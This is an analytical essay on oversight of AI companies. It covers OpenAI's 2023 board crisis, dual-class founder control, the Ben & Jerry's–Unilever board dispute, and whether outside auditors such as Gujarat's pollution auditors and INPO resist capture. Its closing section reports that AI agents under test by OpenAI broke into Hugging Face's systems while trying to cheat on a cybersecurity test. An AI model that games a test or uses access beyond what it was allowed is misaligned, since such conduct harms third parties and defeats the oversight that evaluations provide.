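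Being paid in shares also changes how much risk a person wants the company to take. Suppose a cautious plan keeps a company worth $100 billion, while a reckless one has a 30 percent chance of making it worth $400 billion and otherwise leaves it worthless. An employee with a hundred-thousandth of the shares has $1 million under the cautious plan and an average of $1.2 million under the reckless one. If the company fails, a good AI engineer soon finds another job. The reckless plan appeals much less to an employee paid only in salary, who has a 70 percent chance of losing the job and no share of the winnings.

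A board whose members include no investors and own no shares may therefore be formally independent and still face a workforce that sides with profit. *Amoral Drift* suggests giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. But whoever measures safety would then control everyone's pay. These awards also usually run for three years, while some harms may take far longer to appear. The company could instead pay staff in cash raised by selling bonds that it need not repay if it keeps to its mission, but few investors want such bonds.

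The law professor Roberto Tallarita emphasized the role of investors in a 2023 Harvard Business Review article about OpenAI. He argued that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive" (quoted in Fried and Reiter), because the company needs so much cash. Investors who cannot vote can still refuse to pay for the next model. Gad Weiss, another scholar cited by Fried and Reiter, notes that those who invest in stages can use each stage to press the company to give safety a lower priority. Part of Microsoft's investment reportedly came as cloud computing credits, which OpenAI needed every day.

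A board could in principle accept a smaller and poorer company. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, acknowledged at the 2026 trial that commercial AI products require huge amounts of computing power, but said this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", according to Piedmont Exedra. She may be right about safety research. It is less clear that a lab with little computing power could influence what the leading labs build, and Fried and Reiter expect companies without guardians to take whatever a guarded company gives up.

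### Incentives or a bad explanation

Both theories partly fit the events of November 2023. As *Amoral Drift* would predict, employees with valuable shares and Microsoft, a supplier with a large investment, acted together against a board whose three outside directors had no such stake. Tallarita's argument fits Microsoft's actions better than the employees'. Investors didn't need to withdraw money they had already paid, because the share sale and OpenAI's future supply of computing power gave them enough influence.

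But the case is a poorer test of amoral drift than it seems, because the board had dismissed a popular chief executive for reasons it barely explained, rather than blocked a dangerous product that employees wanted to sell. An employee who cared a great deal about safety could have signed the letter believing that the directors were wrecking the organization for nothing. *Amoral Drift* acknowledges that it "can only speculate" about what the board misjudged.

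Money alone doesn't easily explain how Sutskever and Murati behaved. Both probably had a lot to lose financially, but both had also given the board evidence against Altman. Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was "creating chaos", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Yet she wanted him to stay, pressed the board for fuller reasons and feared that the company would collapse. Sutskever stands by his role in the dismissal, but has said he didn't want OpenAI to be destroyed. Once most of a company's staff seem ready to leave, even someone who agrees with the board has good reason to sign, because the organization they hoped to improve may collapse within days.

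Each signature also mattered very little by itself. Hart and Zingales's reasoning about shareholders seems to apply here, since an employee with doubts could sign as one of 700 without feeling responsible for the result.

The opposing view is that the directors lost because they managed the dismissal badly. Nadella's testimony, Murati's requests for reasons, and WilmerHale's finding that the board acted without a full inquiry all support this. The directors could have prepared a list of incidents, recruited a successor willing to defend the decision, and called Microsoft before the announcement. They may have kept quiet partly to protect the executives who had talked to them, since much of their evidence came from Murati. It is still hard to see why nobody had secured her support beforehand.

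Nadella had his own reasons to blame the board, because Microsoft was a defendant in the lawsuit and its share price had fallen after the dismissal. But directors who expect a powerful investor to be unsympathetic have even more need to be ready to explain their decision.

Toner has consistently defended the decision. In her first interview afterwards, in December 2023, she said that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with what she saw as an intimidation tactic (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). On The TED AI Show in 2024, she said that employees had heard that either Altman would return with a new board of his choosing or OpenAI would be destroyed, and that they had understandably chosen Altman. In testimony for the 2026 trial, she said that safety had become less of a priority as OpenAI added a for-profit business. McCauley testified that "smaller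 interactions gave me real doubt" about trusting Altman, according to Courthouse News.

In November 2026 The Verge's Nilay Patel asked Toner on the podcast Decoder whether she would make the same decision again. She said that of course she would, and that the directors had known it would be painful, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). She also said that we are in a bad position if our hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, so she favors structures that involve more people. Her answer doesn't quite fit WilmerHale's finding that the board had not expected to destabilize the company. Perhaps the directors expected anger and bad press but didn't expect nearly the whole staff to threaten to leave.

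Altman has not accepted former directors' accusations that he was dishonest. When Musk's lawyer asked him about them at the trial, he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was unaware of it (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but that case was about OpenAI's shift toward profit, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman.

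Fried and Reiter are harsher on the board. They think it did too much, whereas most critics of such boards worry that they will do too little. They argue that it nearly wiped out OpenAI's investors and harmed the mission by the board's own standards, because almost all the directors lost their seats and the researchers who seemed most concerned about safety eventually left, some to start potential competitors. Fried and Reiter are right about the outcome for the board, but the researchers' departures are weaker evidence, since some might have left anyway under a chief executive they didn't trust.

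Incentives were probably the larger cause of the board's defeat. A detailed explanation might have kept Murati on the board's side, divided the staff and made Microsoft more patient. It would not have removed the share sale, the dependence on Microsoft's computers or Microsoft's interest in hiring the staff. Much more evidence against Altman has since become public in sworn testimony, and he is still chief executive. The directors had little control over those incentives, but they could have written a better explanation in an afternoon.

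### Companies where a founder holds most of the votes

OpenAI's directors at least had the legal power to dismiss their chief executive. At some companies the chief executive controls the votes that elect the directors. The usual method is to create two classes of shares, with the founder's shares carrying more votes. If each of the founder's shares carries ten votes and everyone else's carries one, a founder who owns a fraction $f$ of all shares has this fraction of the votes:

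$$\text{Founder's share of votes} = \frac{10f}{10f + (1 - f)}$$

The founder has half the votes with one eleventh of the shares (about 9 percent), and about 60 percent of the votes with 13 percent of the shares.

Those last figures are close to Mark Zuckerberg's position at Meta in recent years. His special shares carry ten votes each, so he can win any ordinary shareholder vote even if every other shareholder opposes him. Musk has similar control over SpaceX, which owns xAI. The percentages change as shares are issued and sold. The latest ones are in the stock ownership section of each company's annual proxy statement, or in the prospectus if the company recently went public.

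Founder control can help safety. Hart and Zingales list shares with extra votes among the ways to keep a company from drifting, because a founder with a majority can ignore investors who want faster profits. Zuckerberg or Musk could delay a model for a year and shareholders couldn't vote them out. But the same votes would protect a founder who released a model too early, and a cautious founder can change their mind.

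The founder's successor may also have different views. OpenAI's co-founders once asked Musk what would happen to the organization if he controlled it and then died. According to Altman, who called it a "hair-raising moment", Musk replied that he hadn't thought about it much and might pass it on to his children. Altman said this while defending himself against Musk's lawsuit, so he had reason to make Musk look bad. The question is still worth asking about any company with a controlling founder.

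A safety committee at such a company has less power than its charter implies. Even if it can formally block a release, the founder can usually replace its members by the next annual meeting, so its veto depends on the founder's continued consent. The committee can still be useful. It can make the founder reject a written recommendation instead of never hearing one, and it can keep minutes that stockholders may later obtain in court. Members who resign can explain why in public.

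An outside body with a contract may be in a stronger position than the company's own board. Zuckerberg can replace Meta's directors, but Meta's Oversight Board has its own trustees and several years of funding paid in advance. Meta could still break the contract or decline to renew it, but that would be hard to do without the public noticing. A founder who wanted a real check on AI releases could accept a similar contract covering models instead of posts. Without one, only legislators, regulators and judges can reliably overrule a controlling founder.

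### How to check before a crisis

An outsider can work out much of this in advance, and can usually answer the two legal questions in the table below from a charter or prospectus. OpenAI's founding documents left open the other two questions, which are about money and people.

| Question | Where to look | OpenAI's board in November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can dismiss the members? | Charter, bylaws or trust agreement; the list of large shareholders | Only the directors themselves |
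| Who can change the body's powers? | The clause on amendments and the majority it requires | The directors, within the limits of charity law |
| Who can withdraw money or computing power? | Funding announcements; supply contracts described in a prospectus | Microsoft, and the investors waiting to buy employees' shares |
| Who can leave, and where would they go? | How much of staff pay is in shares; dates of planned share sales; rivals' hiring | Nearly all the staff, to Microsoft |

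The power to overrule or remove an oversight body can change hands without a change to its charter. A new investor, a large supply contract or a planned share sale can shift that power within months, so who holds it is worth rechecking after each one. Legal rules can also change, as they did when OpenAI reorganized in 2025. At Anthropic, a large enough majority of stockholders can end the trustees' powers, so the stockholders' identities matter as much as the trustees'.

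A body that could never win a fight over who runs the company may still be able to block a release, especially if it set the conditions in writing before the tests began. Dismissing a chief executive threatens everyone's shares and gives the staff a person to rally around. Delaying one model by two months costs money, but the company would survive and few engineers would resign over it.

Members can also prepare for a larger conflict by keeping a dated record of the incidents that worry them, agreeing on what they could publish without exposing their informants, and knowing who would run the company immediately afterward. An outsider can't see these preparations but can ask a member whether the body has a plan for the week after an unpopular decision.

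## When members use the body for a cause of their own

Most critics of oversight bodies expect members to give in to the company. OpenAI's directors resisted the company in November 2023, at least for a few days, and some critics accused them of putting an ideology first. In May 2026, Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter made a more careful version of this complaint, arguing that people with the power to override investors can do too much as well as too little, and may even defeat their own cause.

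### Why guardians might do too much

Fried and Reiter consider companies that raise money from investors but also have mission guardians whom the investors didn't choose. Founders who set up a company this way must believe that it should benefit society at large, that directors elected by investors won't see to this, and that guardians can represent society instead. From there the argument has five steps:

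1. Guardians answer to nobody. Investors can't dismiss them, and society has no vote either.
2. Nobody can reward them for success. A company can pay managers more when profits rise, but there is no agreed measure of how much it has benefited humanity.
3. Guardians may therefore do too little. Investors, founders and employees with shares all press for profit, and guardians gain nothing by resisting. This is the usual criticism.
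4. For the same reasons, guardians may do too much. They can impose large losses on investors without losing their seats, and they pay no price if they also set back the mission.
5. This has happened at two of the three companies that have had such guardians, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. Fried and Reiter call the combination of harm to investors and harm to the guardians' own mission "double trouble".

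Fried and Reiter conclude that investors take a serious risk when they can't remove the guardians. Anthropic, the third company, has a kill switch, a rule that lets a large enough majority of stockholders end the guardians' powers. Fried and Reiter think the rule makes a similar disaster there much less likely, but they accept that it also makes the guardians more likely to do too little.

The first four steps are plausible, but we can't predict from them which mistake to expect, because someone with neither a boss nor a bonus may turn out lazy, zealous or excellent. Fried and Reiter don't claim that guardians always fail, and they say they don't know whether society is better off with guardians at OpenAI whom investors can't remove. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fifth step, especially the story of Ben & Jerry's.

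### What Unilever agreed to in 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978, and the company became known for its progressive politics. By 1999 its shares had lost almost half their peak value. The consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000 and agreed to an unusual board to close the deal. Nine of the eleven seats went to independent directors. They would choose their own successors, and only a majority of them could remove one of their number.

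Unilever kept control of finance and operations and the right to appoint the chief executive. The board got "primary responsibility" for the company's historical social mission and the integrity of its brand. A majority of the board could also block any use of the trademark, including a license, that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's essential integrity.

The governing documents left the scope of the mission open to argument. They listed eleven priorities, mostly about sustainability, philanthropy, support for nonprofits and cooperatives, and opposition to growth hormones and genetically modified ingredients. The mission could evolve, but only in ways consistent with its history. The company's charter also described the mission as "progressive, nonpartisan" and committed the company to eliminating injustices in "local, national and international communities". A director who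 wanted to act on a foreign conflict could cite the commitment on injustice, and Unilever could object that the mission was supposed to be nonpartisan.

For two decades the board and Unilever kept their quarrels private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. According to the board, it objected that this would devastate the local economy, and Unilever dropped the plan. The board also supported causes through ice cream flavors, including one for Barack Obama's presidency in 2009. That flavor wasn't nonpartisan in the ordinary sense, so nobody seems to have enforced the word strictly at the time. The independent directors sometimes considered suing Unilever but didn't do so in those years.

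### The Israeli license

An Israeli businessman, Avi Zinger, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream under license since the late 1980s. His territory included areas beyond Israel's 1967 borders, and from about 2014 activists pressed the board to end sales there. Anuradha Mittal, who became the board's chair in 2018, took a growing interest in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. She also ran the Oakland Institute, a nonprofit that received money from the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, where she was a trustee. The Jerusalem Post reported that a watchdog had complained to the US tax authority about a $104,000 payment. The complaint isn't proof of wrongdoing, but holding both posts would have been a good reason for her to leave decisions about such payments to others.

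In July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. Zinger's license was amended that October to cover only the State of Israel, but he kept selling in the territories. He apparently had little choice, because Israeli law forbids companies from refusing customers based on where they live.

On 19 July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022. The announcement included a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive, a Unilever appointee, had ordered that sentence added against the board's wishes. The board then told NBC that the announcement didn't reflect its position and accused Unilever of breaking the acquisition agreement.

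Fried and Reiter infer that the directors wanted to leave Israel altogether, since the law made it impossible to leave only the territories. The inference is reasonable but not certain. The directors' 2020 resolution concerned only the settlements, and they may have objected mainly because the chief executive had overruled them on a subject they considered theirs.

The reaction fell mostly on Unilever. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell its securities, under laws against boycotts of Israel. New York's fund alone held $111 million in Unilever shares. Senators criticized the decision, Zinger sued, and Israel's competition authority opened an investigation.

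In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger, a licensee whose contract was about to expire, by making him the owner of the business in Israel and the territories, with the rights to the brand's name in Hebrew and Arabic. The directors sued the next month and settled in December. Unilever agreed to pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups and, in a later amendment, to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or on helping the farmers who grow them.

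Mittal could choose the groups, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. She named two that supported the campaign to boycott Israel, and Unilever refused. An arbitrator ruled in March 2024 that the refusal was reasonable. Three months later she named two other groups that supported the boycott, and Unilever refused again. Her second choice is perhaps the strongest evidence that she was an ideologue, because by then she knew Unilever would probably refuse, and a charity with the same practical purpose but no position on the boycott might have received the money.

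### The directors' side

The independent directors, by contrast, say Unilever broke its promises and then punished them for objecting. In their second lawsuit, filed in November 2024, they accused it of blocking statements about Gaza, refugees and campus protests. They later alleged that Unilever had removed the chief executive, Dave Stever, in retaliation, audited the foundation to put pressure on Mittal, and withheld money as leverage. BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026) reports these allegations and Unilever's defense that its decisions followed the original agreement and that the brand's mission must stay nonpartisan.

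Unilever spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. Magnum then applied a nine-year term limit to sitting directors, which made Mittal and two others ineligible. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By January, six of the eight members had left, and the two who remained had ties to Magnum and Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

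The foundation had lost its funding from the company in June 2025, after Unilever said the trustees were resisting basic oversight. It later joined the directors' lawsuit. Its president, Liz Bankowski, said the dispute was about whether a company can "weaponize a governance structure" when its earlier commitments become inconvenient. Magnum replied that it was still committed to funding the foundation and had only brought Ben & Jerry's into line with normal practice. Marrow reports both statements in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*.

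Each side has also attacked the other's character. Mittal sued Unilever for defamation in March 2026, claiming that it had tried to "vilify, denigrate and intimidate" her into leaving, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry's Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026). In September Magnum called her "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). The two sides are suing each other, and neither claim helps much in judging whether the license decision was within the board's mandate.

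On 21 August 2026 federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the directors' claims and part of an eighth. He found that the board's powers were "limited and outlined exhaustively" and didn't include suing on behalf of Ben & Jerry's, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026). The ruling was about who may sue, so it doesn't settle whether Unilever censored the board. The former directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue the missed payments on their own behalf, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

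The ruling came after Fried and Reiter's paper and weakens their first premise. They treated the Ben & Jerry's directors as people the owner couldn't remove. But the owner did remove them, by changing the bylaws, and they turned out to be unable to sue in the company's name to defend most of their powers. Fried and Reiter had anticipated this objection and answered that the legality of the removal was in dispute and that everyone had behaved for more than four years as if the directors were untouchable. That is true, but it means that Unilever's caution partly protected the directors, and a bolder owner might have acted in 2021.

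### Did the directors defeat their own aim?

Fried and Reiter accept that losses to investors don't prove that an arrangement failed. If guardians cost investors a lot of money but advance the mission, the arrangement may have worked as intended. So the case against the Ben & Jerry's board depends on whether the board made things worse by its own standards.

In one respect the directors clearly did get the opposite of what they wanted, because they meant to stop the sales and Zinger can now continue them forever. But he was already selling in the territories, and would probably have continued under a renewed license if the board had done nothing. The directors gave up their chance to refuse a later renewal and eventually lost their seats. They also won promises of at least $25 million for causes they supported, although part of that money is still in dispute. "The opposite of their mission"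 is therefore a little too strong, but the directors still made a bad trade. They seem to have overestimated their power, though Fried and Reiter mention that taking a stand may have mattered more to them than succeeding.

The losses to investors are also hard to measure, because nobody has separated the effect of the license from everything else that happened to Unilever. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value very soon after the announcement. But Unilever published disappointing results in the same week, and the headline of the news article they cite for the fall gives rising commodity prices as the cause. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months and a fall in the share price of more than a fifth over six months. Unilever was worth about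 $150 billion beforehand, so a fall of a fifth would be about $30 billion, which is more than either reported loss.

The same caution applies to Alan Jope's resignation as Unilever's chief executive, which Fried and Reiter also mention. He announced his retirement in September 2022, after an activist investor joined Unilever's board and a large takeover attempt failed. The ice cream affair may have contributed, but it was one of several complaints. Some investors even want the independent board to survive. BakeryandSnacks cites a report that a group of Magnum's shareholders asked how the company would preserve the independent board, because they feared the conflict would damage the brand.

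### Was OpenAI's board ideological?

The independent directors at Ben & Jerry's could protect the brand but not run the company. OpenAI's independent directors had full control, and Fried and Reiter count the directors' dismissal of Sam Altman as the second case of double trouble.

Others went further and blamed the directors' beliefs. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist whose firm had invested in OpenAI, wrote in The Information in November 2023 that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism could have set back the benefits of AI. Members of the effective altruism movement try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, and many of them consider advanced AI a threat to human survival. Khosla had some basis for linking the board to the movement. One director, Helen Toner, had worked for Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, and had reportedly clashed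 with Altman over a research paper in which she criticized OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's.

But the beliefs of one or two directors can't explain a decision that needed four votes. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, cast one of those votes and supplied much of the evidence, and his memo to the outside directors accused Altman of lying. The board's public reason was also Altman's lack of candor, which it said was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". A director with no interest in effective altruism could object to being misled. Khosla had invested in OpenAI, so he had a reason to prefer an explanation that made the directors look unreasonable, although he may well have believed it.

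The directors believed that safety was at stake. Two days after the dismissal, the four remaining directors told employees that it was "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". When Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said that their duty couldn't be to let the company die, one director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". That reply is probably the best evidence for the charge of ideology, because the director sounds willing to accept any loss.

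However, it was correct as a statement of the board's duties. OpenAI's mission was to build AI that is safe and benefits all of humanity, and the company had warned investors in writing that this took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. A director isn't an ideologue for acting on the purpose in the company's documents. A safety board would be useless if it refused to consider closing a company that was about to release something that could kill many people.

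The reply was much weaker as a judgment about that week. Closing OpenAI wouldn't have stopped the work, because Microsoft had offered to hire the staff, who would have continued on similar technology at a company without a nonprofit board. A director who wanted to protect humanity needed to show that the move to Microsoft would be safer, and nobody seems to have done so.

It's also unclear that the dismissal made OpenAI less safe, since the researchers who later left might have gone anyway. If the directors had kept quiet, they might have been replaced a few months later without the public ever learning of the complaints about Altman. The board certainly endangered investors for several days, but it's less accurate to say it harmed them, because within three months a share sale valued OpenAI at far more than it had been worth a year earlier.

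Fried doesn't call the directors ideologues. "I'm not saying these people were bad people, or they did the wrong thing," he told Gioino. Fried and Reiter also allow that the directors may simply have disliked Altman. Their theory doesn't depend on extreme beliefs, because a well-meaning guardian who misjudges the situation can do the same damage.

### How much three companies can show

Fried and Reiter found only three companies with both outside investors and guardians whose mission can sharply conflict with profit. These criteria exclude many companies controlled by mission-driven bodies. Patagonia, Bosch and Mozilla have no outside investors of this kind. The Hershey Company and the drug maker Novo Nordisk do, but the trust and foundation that control them need the companies to make money, so they have less reason to clash with investors.

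The definition is sensible, but it leaves very little evidence, because only Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI lacked a kill switch. Both had a public crisis, but even if only half of all such companies would ever have one, two chosen at random would both have one a quarter of the time. Crises look less common when counted per year of operation. Ben & Jerry's went about 21 years before its crisis, and OpenAI went about four after it first took outside investors, which makes two crises in about 25 years. A rate based on two events is only rough.

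We can learn even less from Anthropic. It set up its trust only in 2023, and although it has avoided a public crisis, Fried and Reiter say they don't know whether that is because of the kill switch, the people involved or the company's youth.

Fried disclosed that he had served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of the disputes in the paper, but he did not say which dispute or which side hired him. The authors also thank Larry Summers for comments without mentioning that he had joined OpenAI's board after the dismissal. Neither fact makes the argument wrong, but it would help to know whether one of the parties had paid Fried, especially because the authors side with Unilever on most contested points and themselves call Mittal "anti-Israel".

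### Paid alarm and political bias

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen accused safety advocates more broadly in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle about laws that closed American liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because the laws shut down their competitors. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are executives who want regulation that keeps out rivals, along with people who earn salaries or grants by spreading alarm.

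The idea is useful because it explains how sincere and self-interested people can end up supporting the same rule. AI safety also attracts substantial funding, such as Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. But Andreessen offers little evidence that particular researchers exaggerate for money, and many of them could probably earn more by building models. His firm invests in AI companies, which could lose money under strict regulation, so his argument applies to him too. A financial interest is a reason to check both an expert's warnings and an investor's assurances that there is no danger.

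Conservatives also often accuse ethics and safety staff of writing their own politics into products. Their best-known example is Google's Gemini, which in February 2024 depicted Nazi-era German soldiers as people of various races. Google stopped the model from generating images of people and explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people without allowing for cases where this made no sense. President Trump cited similar errors in a 2025 order against what he called "woke AI".

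The critics were right that someone had built a preference into the product and applied it badly. Much less is known about who was responsible. The error isn't evidence that an oversight body demanded the preference, and a good oversight body might have caught the error before release. Political bias can also get into a product without an ethics team's involvement. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from xAI, began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to its instructions.

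Such a charge counts against an oversight body only if a critic can show that its members asked for the biased behavior, or knew about it and defended it for political reasons. Minutes or a written recommendation could show this, whereas a member's voting record or social media posts could at most be a good reason to look for such evidence.

### A test for ideologues

An outsider can ask whether the member's cause was in the body's mandate, whether the member recorded reasons and stayed open to evidence, and whether the action served the stated aim. Answering these questions takes some judgment. The table applies them to members of three boards, including the eight on Axon's ethics board who voted against the company's Taser drone pilot.

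| | Ben & Jerry's directors, 2021 | OpenAI's directors, 2023 | Axon's eight, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the cause in the mandate? | Disputed; licensing was, but the mission had to be nonpartisan | Yes | Yes |
| Did they record reasons and stay open to evidence? | They passed a resolution a year earlier, but there is little sign of what would have changed their minds | They had a long memo, but held no full inquiry and gave few public reasons | Yes; they studied the best case for the weapon and published their reasons |
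| Did the action serve the aim? | Mostly not | Apparently not | Partly; Axon paused the project but continued its research |

Answering the question about the mandate requires reading the whole purpose clause, not just the words that one side quotes. It also helps to imagine a member with the opposite politics. A conservative on Ben & Jerry's board could easily have agreed that the board should discuss trademark licenses, but might have wondered why it chose this country and not others. A good answer would have been a general rule about where the company sells, applied to every disputed territory.

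The question about evidence is the most useful, because a member can answer it before anything goes wrong. A member who opposes releasing a model should be able to name a test result or safeguard that would change their vote, and so should a supporter be able to name a result that would stop the release. Members who can't do this may still be right, but the body would be voting between fixed opinions.

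Judging members by results takes more care, because a sensible decision can turn out badly. They deserve blame only for consequences they could have foreseen, such as a supplier hiring the staff or an owner bypassing them. By that standard both boards made serious mistakes, but only the Ben & Jerry's case gives much support to the charge of ideology, mainly because of what the board's chair did after the arbitrator ruled against her. The record at OpenAI fits a rushed attempt to carry out the board's mandate at least as well as it fits ideology.

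## Whether outside auditors and evaluators are any harder to capture

People who distrust a company's own oversight body usually ask for an outside auditor, who has no board seat to lose and doesn't report to the chief executive. But the company normally chooses and pays the auditor, so it can still reward leniency. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was a well-qualified outside firm, but it kept its doubts from Enron's directors.

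### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, four economists measured how much the fee matters. In 1996 the state's High Court introduced yearly audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. An audit firm visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in its smoke and wastewater, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the firm.

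*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the audit system's safeguards, which were respectable on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for false reports. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

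The researchers worked with the regulator on a trial that covered the audits for 2009 and 2010. It included 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system, and the researchers changed four things for the rest:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that firm.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
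- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average was still 45,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported plants as within the legal limit 29 percent of the time. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than implausibly low ones. The reform cut false passes by 23 percentage points, to about 6 percent. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system understated pollution by 0.30 standard deviations, a measure of how much readings normally vary. The reform reduced that understatement by 50 to 70 percent.

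Plants with the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visits. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions the most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

Some audit firms worked under both systems, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. The effect remained when the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems, so the same firms reported more honestly when the plant couldn't choose or pay them. Hiring new auditors on the old terms would probably have produced similarly dishonest reports, even if there was some truth in calling the existing auditors grifters.

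We can't tell from the experiment how much each change contributed, because the plants got them as a package. The accuracy bonus is a partial exception, since it began a year later. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that it further improved reporting, but they didn't assign the bonus to some auditors and withhold it from others.

They argue that each part depends on the others. A well-paid auditor can still take a bribe if nobody repeats the readings. Repeating them does little if a plant can reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract. And an auditor whom nobody can dismiss will still skip measurements if the fee doesn't cover them. The reasoning is plausible, but the trial doesn't show what would happen if a government adopted only the cheapest part.

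Two other conditions made the reform easier in Gujarat than it might be elsewhere. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, so an honest report had consequences. The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, which left open who would pay for a permanent one.

### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) seems at first to contradict the results from Gujarat. American utilities founded it in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and they fund it. When the institute described itself in the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, its board consisted of twelve chief executives and two presidents of member utilities. One would expect an inspector to be very lenient when its clients fund it and fill its board.

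By most accounts, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's own safety body, has not been captured. INPO sends teams of experienced operators, including staff from other utilities, to every plant and rates what they find. According to a presentation from CSIS, a Washington think tank, the reports are confidential, but a plant's rating affects its insurance premiums. If managers are slow to fix a problem, INPO takes it to their superiors, as far up as the company's board. Its pressure can lead to a shutdown or a change of leadership.

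The best-known example is Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant. Federal regulators shut it in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner, Philadelphia Electric, a scathing letter about its management, and the company's top executives left within months.

Utilities tolerate this because a lenient inspection of someone else's plant could ruin them. The federal Price-Anderson Act makes all reactor owners contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. Devanney, a critic of the federal regulator, calls the law a "suicide pact" and thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. A textile plant in Gujarat, by contrast, lost nothing when an auditor went easy on the plant next door. Most utilities also had regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so they could show one another their mistakes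 without losing customers.

The evidence that INPO made plants safer is encouraging but not very strong. By INPO's own account, workers' radiation doses and the rate of industrial accidents both fell to about a seventh of their 1980s levels, and most plants went a year without an automatic emergency shutdown. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Since plants weren't assigned to INPO at random, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused. Some members resisted INPO for its first five years, until a review by senior executives gave it more authority.

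INPO has always worked alongside a government regulator. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling. The commission's co-chair, Bill Reilly, said that any such body would supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010). The commission's final report recommended both the industry body and strong regulation, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. Having both seems sensible, because outsiders can't read INPO's reports and have to trust that somebody acts on them.

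### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. OpenAI then let outsiders investigate. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

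The assessors had two days on site at first and returned twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

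The investigators were candid about these weaknesses, and OpenAI could have refused to let them in. But OpenAI decided when they could come and how long they could stay, and an investigation after an attack can help prevent only later attacks.

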